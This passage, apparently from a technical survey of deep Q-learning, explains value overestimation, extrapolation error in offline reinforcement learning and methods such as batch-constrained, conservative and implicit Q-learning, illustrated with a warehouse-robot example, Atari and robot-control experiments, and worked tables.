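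*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability* also supports Park, with small experiments on chains of states. The network was large enough to represent the correct values almost exactly, yet its errors were larger and more erratic on a chain of 32 steps than on chains of 2 or 8. This comparison used only one run per chain. In a separate test with five runs, the errors grew as γ approached 1. DQN's usual γ of 0.99 partly avoids the problem on Atari, because a reward 300 steps away counts for only 5 per cent of its value, but a task where such rewards matter needs a higher γ.

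Park's post notes that multi-step returns shorten the chain of estimates only by a constant factor. With 64-step returns, a task of 4,096 steps needs 64 links, and a task twice as long needs twice as many. *Transitive RL* (2025) replaces this chain in goal-reaching tasks. It estimates the value of a long route by joining two shorter ones, so a route of 4,000 steps takes about 12 halvings. *GTRL* (2026) found that this rule converges to the value of the luckiest route in the data and never trains on a state and goal that no recorded trajectory connects. It proposes restoring one-step targets for single transitions and still joining routes for long distances.

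The results from 2026 suggest that Q-learning can handle longer tasks if its targets change. Xu and colleagues reached an average success rate of 82 per cent on eight robot tasks that last 1,000 to 5,000 steps, compared with 53 per cent for 100-step returns, although they ran each task only once. Their policy chose movements for 25 steps at a time, so a task required about 40 to 200 decisions, which is close to Park's limit of 100.

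### What an engineer can infer from stable values

A value outside the possible range means the network is wrong. If no reward exceeds r in size, no value can exceed r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ) in size, and knowledge of the task often gives a tighter limit, such as zero in the humanoid maze. The engineer should record the largest values throughout training, because many values in the Atari experiments passed a million and came back down, and a check at the end would have missed them.

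Values inside the range can still be badly wrong. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a "self-reinforcing trap" that could produce such values. A network represents neighbouring states similarly, so a reward for one action also raises the value of that action in the next state. The maximum then selects the same action there, which raises the target again. If the two values rise together, they settle at r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that is 100, the largest value that passes the Atari test, even though the true value is 1 if no further reward follows.

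The evidence for the trap is limited. In the game Alien, the highest-valued next action was unusually often the same as the previous one. But Alien takes place in a maze, where continuing in the same direction is often correct. The proposed remedy prevents the target from repeating an action that has just earned a reward. This clearly helped in Alien, but in three other games it made little difference or slightly lowered the score.

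The full method also caps the targets, averages several networks and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown far larger than the rest. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience each, it slightly outperformed BBF, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, on two of three averages of the game scores, which are scaled so that 1 equals the human tester's score.

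| Average over 26 games | New method | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 1.070 | 1.045 |
| Median | 1.045 | 0.917 |
| Mean | 1.799 | 2.247 |

A low, steady training loss is also weak evidence that the values are accurate, because it shows only that neighbouring values are consistent with one another. If every value in a long task is 50 points too high and γ is 0.99, the target at each step is 49.5 points too high, so the estimate and its target differ by only half a point.

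A better check is to run the policy and compare its returns with the predicted values, especially at the starting states, where errors from the whole task accumulate. Even if the two match closely, the network may have undervalued a better action that the policy never tried, because the returns reflect only the actions it took.

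## Values for actions and situations missing from the data

A Q-network outputs a value for every action in every state, including actions nobody has tried there. Suppose the warehouse robot learns from records of operators who always sent it to recharge when its battery was low. The records contain no example of working on a low battery, which would earn 30 points and shut the robot down. A table of values would keep its starting value for that action. A network extrapolates from similar cases, and because working on a charged battery is worth 100, it might output 120 for working on a low one.

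The error then spreads to actions that the records cover well. The target for working on a charged battery becomes 19 + 0.9 × 120 = 127 instead of 100. Recharging a low battery now has a value of 0.9 × 127 = 114.3, which is less than the 120 estimated for working, so the greedy policy keeps the robot working until it shuts down. Starting with a charged battery, the robot earns 19 + 0.9 × 30 = 46 points instead of 100.

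### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error, meaning error in the values of state-action pairs that are rare or absent in the training data. It enters through the target whenever the policy chooses an action in the next state that has few or no examples there. Fujimoto et al. trace it to three sources.

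If the training data contains neither a given state-action pair nor similar pairs, the network's value estimate for that pair can be wrong by any amount. The robot's estimate of 120 is an error of this kind.

**A biased model of the transitions.** When outcomes are random, training uses their frequencies in the dataset in place of the true probabilities. Suppose an action damages the robot once in a hundred uses on average, and the dataset contains 20 uses. There is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 caused damage, in which case training treats the action as safe. If outcomes were not random, a single example would be enough to avoid this error.

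The usual loss gives every recorded transition equal weight, so the network fits common actions best, even if the learned policy prefers rare ones. If the records contain 990 recharges and 10 jobs at low battery, an error of 10 points on each job adds about as much to the total squared error as an error of 1 point on each recharge. Giving rare examples more weight can help, but not where there are no examples.

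Extrapolation can make a value too low or too high. But taking the maximum favors values that are too high, so these errors add to the maximization bias.

An online learner can correct an overrated action by trying it. If the robot works on a low battery because its network outputs 120 for that action, it earns 30 points and shuts down, and the new transition has a target of 30. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that such errors can even help an online agent explore by leading it to actions it knows little about. An offline learner never gets the new transition, so however long it trains, it has no data that contradicts the 120. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still treat this as a central difficulty and try to reduce it by computing targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

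### Three experiments with a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much extrapolation error harms performance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method related to DQN that handles continuous actions. In each experiment, one DDPG agent trained offline on transitions collected by another.

| Experiment | Training data | Result for the offline agent |
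|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | everything an agent experienced in a million steps, with a lot of noise added to its actions | unstable values, poor performance |
| Concurrent | the buffer of an agent training at the same time, with less noise | diverging values, far behind the other agent in every trial |
| Imitation | a million transitions from a trained expert | rapidly diverging values, failed to learn |

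The agent failed on expert data because every recorded action was a good one. Nothing in the data kept the estimated values of bad actions low, so the actor soon moved towards actions the expert would never have taken. A program that only copied the expert would have avoided this problem because it would not have compared the expert's actions with any others.

In the concurrent experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but they started with different networks and only one controlled the robot. Only that agent learned well, with stable value estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues responded with batch-constrained Q-learning, which limits the agent to actions similar to those in the data.

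The problem might be less severe for DQN than in these results, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a continuous range of torques contains infinitely many untried ones.

### The tandem effect

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with Double DQN on 57 Atari games. An active agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent starts with different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but it plays only when the researchers test it. The design follows a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

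The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active one. Ostrovski and colleagues call this the tandem effect, and they also found it with R2D2, on MinAtar and on simple control tasks. The passive agent did well in Pong, which has only three actions and many states where the choice between them has no lasting consequences.

After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive networks' greedy actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across the games. The networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred but agreed less about the others. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since the gaps in value between actions in Atari games are often small. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

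### Bootstrapping amplifies the problem

Bootstrapping amplifies errors in the values because it can spread one inflated value to many others, but the passive agent can fail without it. Ostrovski and colleagues tested the role of bootstrapping by computing the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks. Both agents then trained towards the same targets, which were enough for the active agent to learn to play. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games.

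Another experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent for an eighth, a quarter or half of the usual time, then froze its policy and had it keep collecting data. A copy with identical weights continued training on that data. The copy started out playing well, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on the frozen contents of the replay buffer, which came from many versions of the policy, the decline was slower but otherwise similar.

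The decline also occurred when the copy used SARSA, whose target has no maximum, and when it learned from the actual returns of recorded games, which involve no bootstrapping. In both cases the network learned accurate values for the actions the frozen policy usually took, but not for the others. If ε is 0.01 and there are 18 actions, an agent takes any particular non-greedy action only about once in 1,800 steps, so the data barely constrain its estimated value. Updates for other actions still change that estimate, and if it rises above the estimate for the usual action, the greedy policy changes.

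Ostrovski and colleagues also varied the data and the networks to find out what widens or narrows the difference between the two agents' scores.

| Change | Difference between active and passive agents |
|---|---|
| More random actions by the active agent | much smaller |
| Replay buffer two or four times as large | somewhat smaller, but mostly just delayed |
| More updates on the same data | larger |
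| Wider networks, on simple control tasks | smaller |
| Deeper networks, on simple control tasks | larger |
| Passive training of the output layer only | none |
| 10 to 20 per cent of training data from the passive agent's own play | much smaller |
| 50 per cent from its own play | none |

The result for the output layer resembles an earlier one, in which policy churn also fell sharply when training changed only the last layer. More random actions help because they supply examples of actions that would otherwise be missing, but they also lower the active agent's score in games that need precise control. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose, left the tandem effect about as strong as before.

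Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data. However, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi obtained strong results on Atari in 2020 with purely offline training. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the difference, because the 2020 study used the transitions from an entire training run, about 200 times as many as Ostrovski and colleagues' replay buffer holds. The amount of data needed probably depends on the game.

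### Untried actions and unfamiliar states

When the data cover a state but not all of its actions, the agent can choose among the actions that have been well tested. This restriction does not help in an unfamiliar state, where no actions have been tested and all their values are extrapolations. The remedies then are to collect data from a wider range of states, or to recognise that the state is unfamiliar and hand over to a person or a simpler rule.

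An overrated action can take the agent somewhere the behaviour policy never went, where the agent has even less data on which to base its next choice. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* by repeating the tandem experiment with DreamerV3. Unlike DQN, DreamerV3 trains a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and then trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. The model's prediction error roughly measures how unfamiliar a state is.

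Chen and colleagues compared active and offline agents on 31 robot-control and game tasks. The offline agents often scored lower, and the world model's errors were much larger on the states the offline agents reached during tests. In a small maze, only the active agent steered a point to the goal. Locations on its route had appeared a median of 650 times in the data, compared with 37 for the tandem agent and 54.5 for an offline agent that had the whole dataset from the start. Both offline agents wandered into an area the data covered poorly, returned to a familiar area by chance, and then strayed into another poorly covered area.

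The tandem agent performed worse than the active agent even when the researchers gave it an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step of training. The difference was minimal in some tasks and large in others. Errors in the policy therefore contributed to the problem, along with unfamiliar states. Prediction error is also an imperfect sign of poor performance, because an agent can sometimes act well in a state that the model predicts badly.

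Offline agents did even worse when they trained only on the second half of the active agent's data, collected after it had become skilled. This agrees with the imitation experiment on Hopper. Another reason for the failure is that an expert's records contain few of the situations that follow a mistake, so an agent trained on them learns little about how to recover from one.

Chen and colleagues found two remedies, both of which widen the range of states in the data. One was to reward the agent that collects the data for exploring. Offline agents trained on purely exploratory data usually matched or outperformed the agent that collected it. On hard tasks, however, this data included too much irrelevant behaviour, and mixing task and exploration rewards could work better.

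The other remedy was to let the offline agent collect some data of its own. About 10 per cent was enough to restore performance, in line with the tandem results for Double DQN. The agent needed an average of just 5.67 per cent if it collected data only when the model's error on test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the training data. Measuring the error on test runs means running the policy, so this method is unsuitable where even a short trial would be dangerous.

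### Forgetting rare disasters

An online agent can lose important data by performing well. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe how this happens to DQN. Early in training, the agent has accidents and learns to avoid them. The replay buffer keeps only recent transitions, so with the usual Atari settings, it no longer contains any accidents after a million safe steps, or about 18.5 hours of play. Further updates can then change the value estimates near the danger, and nothing corrects them until the agent has another accident.

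A larger penalty for accidents does not solve this, because the buffer discards the penalty along with the accident. Keeping every transition does not solve it either, because the accidents' share of the training data shrinks toward zero as safe experience accumulates.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a toy game called Adventure Seeker. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each action moves it about 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. At every step it earns a reward equal to its position, so it earns more higher up. The episode ends if it falls off either end. A good policy moves right when the agent is below some threshold and left when it is above. DQN learned to avoid falling quickly, but with more training its policy collapsed into always moving right. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving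 cart, DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

Intrinsic fear, a proposed remedy, adds a second network, F, that estimates the probability of a disaster within a set number of steps. F trains on equal numbers of safe states and states that came shortly before a disaster, and the method stores the dangerous states permanently. The method subtracts λF(s′) from DQN's target, where λ sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with this penalty stopped falling within 14 runs.

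Sampling disasters more often when training DQN brought no improvement. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent needs a warning zone around the disaster. In Cart-Pole, a warning five steps ahead often came too late to save the pole, so they widened the zone to 20 steps.

The penalty can make the agent too cautious. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction p of its time in the warning zone. Lipton and colleagues proved that, with an accurate F, the penalty then reduces average reward per step by at most λp. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so even with p = 0.01 the limit is 0.4, which is large when the highest possible reward is 1. Someone must also specify which states count as disasters. On the Atari game Seaquest, where they counted every lost life as a disaster, the agent scored more points but lost lives at a similar rate.

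Saving a DQN's weights prevents further forgetting, but the network may already have forgotten which actions are dangerous. A long training record without accidents is weak evidence that it still assigns low values to those actions, because the longer it trains without accidents, the fewer accidents remain in its data.

### Altered and simplified games

Even an agent with plenty of data can meet states missing from its training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. They made the variations by overwriting values in a game's memory while it ran. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier or should make no difference to a person, because an agent could do badly in a harder game due to the difficulty alone.

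After 200 million frames of training on the original games, DQN and other agents were tested on the variations without further training. The table lists DQN's interquartile mean scores.

| Game | Change | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 |
| Boxing | agent's boxer is red | 92 | −2 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 |
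| Breakout | all bricks are red | 123 | 144 |
| Space Invaders | shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 | 475 |
| Frostbite | ice floes are aligned and do not move | 5,431 | 198 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 | 19 |
| Star Gunner | flying enemies do not move | 59,269 | 235,031 |

In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that trained agents rely on this cue. When the opponent stands still, the cue is misleading, although the game is no harder. The agent had no reason to learn to ignore the opponent's paddle in the original game, because relying on it worked.

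Some of the scores are hard to compare directly. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys removes one source of points, so a lower score does not by itself mean worse play. But a score of 19 means that the agent rarely collected the fruit or reached the baby either, although nothing stood in its way. To allow for such differences, Blüml and colleagues also measured the relative change in performance after subtracting the score of random play:

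change = [ (altered − random on altered) − (original − random on original) ] / |original − random on original|

For Breakout with a red paddle and ball, this is about −98 per cent if random play still scores about 1.7 points.

They also tested more than 120 people on 15 games and one variation of each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone played the variation last and could keep learning, while the agents' weights were fixed. But practice alone can hardly explain the difference between people and DQN in a game like Pong, where the agent went from winning easily to losing badly.

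Other learning methods had similar difficulties. IMPALA, an actor-critic method, did best among the deep networks, but its performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that received a list of objects instead of an image, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in their performance.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended these tests by rebuilding the games in code that lets researchers change the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, with three runs per game, then tested them on the modified versions. Performance fell in most cases, including in simplified games and in versions where only the graphics had changed. PPO does not choose actions by taking a maximum over Q-values, so the greedy step cannot be the only reason that agents fail in altered games.

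Delfosse and colleagues caution that some game modifications are not fair tests. One version of Asteroids, for instance, punishes the player for shooting, which an agent trained on the original game could not have learned. Changes to the graphics are easier to interpret because they alter the input but not the best action.

Restricting an agent to actions from its training data would not solve the problem in Pong or Breakout, since all the actions were familiar and only the states were new. Delfosse and colleagues suggest varying the graphics and rules at random during training. This would make more states familiar, but only for the kinds of change the designer included.

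## Learning and choosing actions within the data

An offline learner can't test a mistaken estimate, such as the value of 120 for working the warehouse robot on a low battery, but it can avoid relying on it. It can leave unrecorded actions out of the targets, lower their values, or rule them out when it turns the values into a policy. Many methods do more than one of these.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

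Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions in the next state. Batch-constrained Q-learning takes it only over the actions that the data contain there:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in s′

The robot's records contain only recharging when the battery is low, so the 120 never enters a target. The value of working on a charged battery becomes 19 + 0.9 × 90 = 100, and the value of recharging a low one becomes 0.9 × 100 = 90, both of which are correct.

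Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table and outcomes are not random, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy. The proof also requires a recorded action for every state reached in the data, unless the episode ended there. Complete recordings of episodes always meet this condition. The guarantee does not cover random outcomes, because the constraint still allows a recorded action whose rare harmful outcomes happen to be missing from the data.

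A video game rarely shows exactly the same screen twice, so the DQN version replaces "recorded in this state" with an estimate. A second network learns to imitate the data and outputs G(a|s), the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. An action stays available if

G(a|s) / max G(·|s) > τ.

The training target and the final policy both use the highest-valued action that passes this test. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and raising it towards 1 makes the policy imitate the most common action.

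Suppose the two networks give these outputs in some state:

| Action | Behaviour probability | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 5 |
| B | 0.28 | 6 |
| C | 0.02 | 11 |

A plain argmax takes C. With τ = 0.3, an action needs a probability above 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21, so the policy excludes C and takes B. This is the right choice if C's estimated value of 11 is an error, but it loses 5 points if the estimate is correct. The rule depends only on C's share of the data, not the number of examples. It would exclude C whether the data covered a hundred similar states, with about two examples of C, or a million, with about 20,000.

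The original version, designed for continuous actions, generates several actions similar to the recorded ones, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, including the Hopper experiments in which DDPG had failed. Its value estimates were stable, and it matched or outperformed the behaviour policy in every task. It did much better than an expert whose actions were random 30 per cent of the time and noisy otherwise. Plain imitation did best when the expert's data contained no such random or noisy actions.

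In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) introduced the DQN version and tested it on nine Atari games. They trained a DQN online for 10 million steps, froze it, and recorded another 10 million steps of its play. The frozen DQN took random actions 20 per cent of the time in four out of five episodes, and almost never in the rest.

An ordinary DQN trained on these recordings played poorly. A distributional DQN did better but still generally scored below the policy that had collected the data, even though that policy took some random actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning outperformed every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the frozen DQN playing without the added random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore described it as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning,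 at least when the data contain little exploration.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but add a penalty to the loss:

loss = ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y)² + α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises the values of actions that it takes less often. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero.

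Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very likely to be no higher than its true value in any state in the data. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's own actions, not each action separately. To see the difference, suppose that A, B and C really are worth 5, 6 and 11, that the episode ends after one action, and that the policy always takes C. The penalty changes an action's value by

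−α × (policy probability / behaviour probability − 1).

With α = 0.2, the estimate for C falls by 0.2 × 49 = 9.8 to 1.2, while the estimates for A and B rise by 0.2 to 5.2 and 6.2. The policy's estimated value is 1.2, below its true value of 11. But the estimates for A and B are too high, and a greedy step would switch from C to B, which is worth 5 points less. So the bound prevents the policy's value from being overestimated, but it doesn't guarantee that the best action has the highest estimate.

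The necessary α shrinks as the data grow, but it also depends on how random the rewards and transitions are, which the user seldom knows. The basic proof covers only states in the data and assumes a table of values, although Kumar and colleagues extend it to some types of network. Dropping the term that raises the values of recorded actions would give a lower bound for each action separately, but the estimates would be lower than necessary.

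For a list of actions, a common version replaces the average over the policy's actions with a smooth approximation of the maximum:

penalty = α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

For the values 5, 6 and 11, the logarithm is 11.01. The recorded actions average 0.70 × 5 + 0.28 × 6 + 0.02 × 11 = 5.40, so the penalty is 5.61α. It pushes down the value of C and pushes up the value of A until the squared errors on their own examples balance the push. B ends slightly below 6, because it counts for more in the smooth maximum once C's value has fallen. If the targets stay at 5, 6 and 11, training settles on these values:

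| α | A | B | C | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 | C |
| 0.2 | 5.15 | 5.95 | 6.29 | C |
| 0.3 | 5.21 | 5.86 | 5.75 | B |

A small change in α can therefore alter which action the policy selects. If C had no examples, there would be no squared error to keep its value from falling.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially when the data came from a mixture of policies.

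### Implicit Q-learning

A method can also avoid evaluating unrecorded actions during training. SARSA does this by using the next action in the data, but it then learns the value of the behaviour policy instead of a better one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) changes the loss so that the value of a state reflects its better recorded actions.

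Their method trains a second network, V(s), on the differences u = Q(s, a) − V(s) for recorded actions. The loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. The target for Q is then

y = r + γV(s′).

This τ is unrelated to the threshold in batch-constrained Q-learning. With τ = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally, so V is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among them. In the example with A, B and C, V is 5.40 for τ = 0.5, 5.67 for 0.7, 6.17 for 0.9 and 9.11 for 0.99. A rare action therefore has little influence unless τ is very high, and a very high τ makes training harder. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for walking robots and 0.9 for mazes.

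The method needs separate networks for Q and V so that it does not overvalue an action because of lucky outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. Applying the uneven loss directly to these returns, with τ = 0.9, would give the action a value of 90. Implicit Q-learning first averages over the outcomes with an ordinary squared error, which gives 50, and applies the uneven loss only when it compares actions.

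Kostrikov and colleagues compared the method with others on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. The "ant" in the maze tasks is a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives average scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. The one-step method learns the value of the behaviour policy and then improves on that policy once.

| Method | Walking and running (9 datasets) | Ant mazes (6 datasets) |
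|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Imitation of the best 10 per cent of episodes | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| One-step improvement | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.9 | 63.0 |

The walking and running datasets include many good episodes, so copying the best tenth of episodes works almost as well as learning values. The larger mazes have few or no complete good routes in their data, so an agent has to join parts of different episodes. This requires passing values back over many steps, which both conservative and implicit Q-learning do. Implicit Q-learning also trained about four times as fast. It did not score highest on every dataset, and on one from the smallest maze it scored 62.2 against 84.0 for conservative Q-learning.

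After training, simply choosing the action with the highest Q-value would bring back the extrapolation errors that the training avoided, so the method also needs a safer way to extract a policy.

### Alternatives to the plain argmax

Advantage-weighted cloning trains a policy π to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones. It maximises

average of exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]) × log π(a|s).

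The term in square brackets is the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the usual value of the state. With β = 0, the objective is plain imitation. A policy flexible enough to fit the objective exactly gives each action a probability proportional to its behaviour probability times exp(βQ). An action with no examples gets a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

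Value maximisation with a cloning penalty is a common choice for continuous actions. It maximises

average of Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where π(s) is the policy's average action in state s and a is the recorded one. The first term moves the policy towards higher estimated values, and the second keeps the recorded actions likely. A larger α keeps the policy closer to imitation. Unlike advantage-weighted cloning, this objective can move the policy slightly beyond the recorded actions. That helps if the Q-values are still accurate there.

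Best-of-N selection does not train a new policy. It samples N actions from a model of the behaviour policy and takes the one with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax Q(s, aᵢ), over sampled actions a₁, …, a_N

If an action has probability p under the behaviour policy, it is among the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For action C, this is 18 per cent when N = 10 and 87 per cent when N = 100. The next table shows how often each rule takes each action in the example.

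| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Plain argmax | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Threshold of 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Advantage-weighted cloning, β = 0.25 | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| Advantage-weighted cloning, β = 1 | 7% | 8% | 85% |
| Best of 10 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Best of 100 | 0% | 13% | 87% |

If the estimates are all correct, the average return rises with N, from 5.40 with one sample to 6.89 with ten and 10.34 with a hundred. If C is really worth 0, the average return rises only from 5.18 with one sample to 5.30 with three, then falls to 4.87 with ten and 0.80 with a hundred. A few samples help because they let the policy choose B over A. Adding more mostly makes the policy more likely to sample C and choose it because its value is overestimated.

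### Does value learning or extraction limit performance?

Much of the research on offline learning tries to improve the value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is the right priority. They trained the values first and extracted a policy afterwards, so they could combine different methods and vary the amount of data for each step separately. Their tests covered eight environments and more than 15,000 training runs.

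The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. On a simulated walking robot with exploratory data, the same implicit Q-learning gave scores of 99 with advantage-weighted cloning, 140 with best-of-N selection and 191 with value maximisation plus a cloning penalty. Value maximisation matched or outperformed advantage-weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

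Park and colleagues give several reasons for this. Advantage-weighted cloning can only reweight the recorded actions. Its exponential weights also let a few examples dominate, since a weight of e¹⁰ is almost 3,000 times as large as a weight of e². With a small dataset, the policy then overfits those few examples.

In a large ant maze with sparse rewards and long routes, the value estimates were the main limit on performance. All three extraction methods scored 0 with SARSA values and between 12 and 24 with values from implicit Q-learning. So a better extraction method cannot make up for values that contain no useful information about a distant goal.

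The policies also made mistakes in unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues let trained policies continue learning online in six tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many cases, accuracy improved in the states the policy itself visited but did not change in states from the original data. Performance tracked accuracy in the visited states. Offline methods may therefore already do about as well as they can in familiar states, with their performance depending on what they do elsewhere. Adding noise to an expert's actions while collecting data also generally improved the learned policy, because the data covered more states.

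These comparisons show what each method can achieve after tuning. Park and colleagues chose the strength of each extraction method separately for each setting, and someone who has only a fixed dataset may have no reliable way to do that.

### Separating imitation from ranking

Actor-critic methods usually train the actor on the critic's estimates. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out that in offline learning, an improved actor collects no new data to correct the critic, but the critic's errors can still pull the actor away from the existing data. They therefore train the actor only to imitate the data and use the critic only to rank the actor's suggestions, a method called best-of-N selection.

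Across 30 simulated robot tasks, this raised the average success rate with an implicit Q-learning critic from 47.89 to 68.49 per cent. Even an ordinary Q-learning critic reached about 61 per cent. The gain was smaller for Transitive RL, whose original version trains the actor by value maximisation, with the average rising from about 51 to 57 per cent.

A test on a puzzle task separates the effect of ranking from the effect of training the actor by pure imitation. The table shows success rates with an implicit Q-learning critic on this task and on a task with two cubes.

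| Number of candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle, critic-trained actor | 32% | 64% | 72% | 65% | 69% | 66% |
| Puzzle, imitation actor | 0% | 32% | 64% | 76% | 78% | 76% |
| Two cubes, imitation actor | 5% | 69% | 77% | 69% | 69% | 62% |

On the puzzle, ranking alone raised the success rate of the critic-trained actor from 32 to as much as 72 per cent. Replacing that actor with an imitation actor raised the best result only to 78 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing several candidates. The critic's ranking was essential, since choosing at random among 32 candidates in the cube task succeeded only 7 per cent of the time.

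In the cube task, success fell with more than four candidates. Lin and colleagues think that larger samples contain more unusual actions whose values the critic overestimates, as in the example where C is really worth 0. A designer can change N without retraining anything, but still has to find the right number. Best-of-N selection also cannot choose an action that the imitation model never suggests, so it may miss a good action that is very rare in the data.

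### Guidance that exploits the critic

A program can also use the critic's gradient to improve an action just before taking it. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with policies that turn random noise into an action over several steps. At each step, the gradient shows how to change the action to raise its estimated value.

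The results depended on where they computed this gradient. One earlier method computes it at the half-finished action, which is still partly noise and unlike anything in the critic's training data. Their own method, Q-Guided Flow, first estimates the finished action, then computes the gradient there.

On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, the earlier method found actions with higher estimated values than any other method, including best-of-N selection, but it performed poorly. Its actions were also the furthest from those in the dataset, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the critic. Q-Guided Flow reached slightly lower estimated values but performed much better. Estimated value is therefore a poor way to compare extraction methods, because a method that finds more of the critic's errors gets a higher score.

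Q-Guided Flow outperformed choosing the best of 4 samples. Choosing the best of 16 did slightly better than Q-Guided Flow but used much more computation. Q-Guided Flow can also exploit errors in the critic, and its performance dropped when the guidance was too strong. In some tasks, training the critic on only a quarter of the data also hurt performance. Training the imitation policy on a quarter of the data made little difference, so in these tests the method depended more on accurate values than on a good starting policy.

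### The costs of pessimism

Constraints and penalties can prevent useful actions as well as harmful ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that conservative Q-learning scored lower as the random share grew. The algorithm's penalty pulls the policy towards actions that are common in the data, even if most of them are bad. But a larger random share also leaves fewer expert examples, which could explain part of the decline.

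Lin and colleagues varied α for conservative Q-learning in the cube task. The policy took the fewest unusual actions at α = 2 but succeeded most often at α = 10, so staying close to the data is not a reliable measure of success either. Increasing the penalty further reduced success without keeping the policy any closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty compresses all the values, so the critic's estimates no longer separate good actions from ordinary ones.

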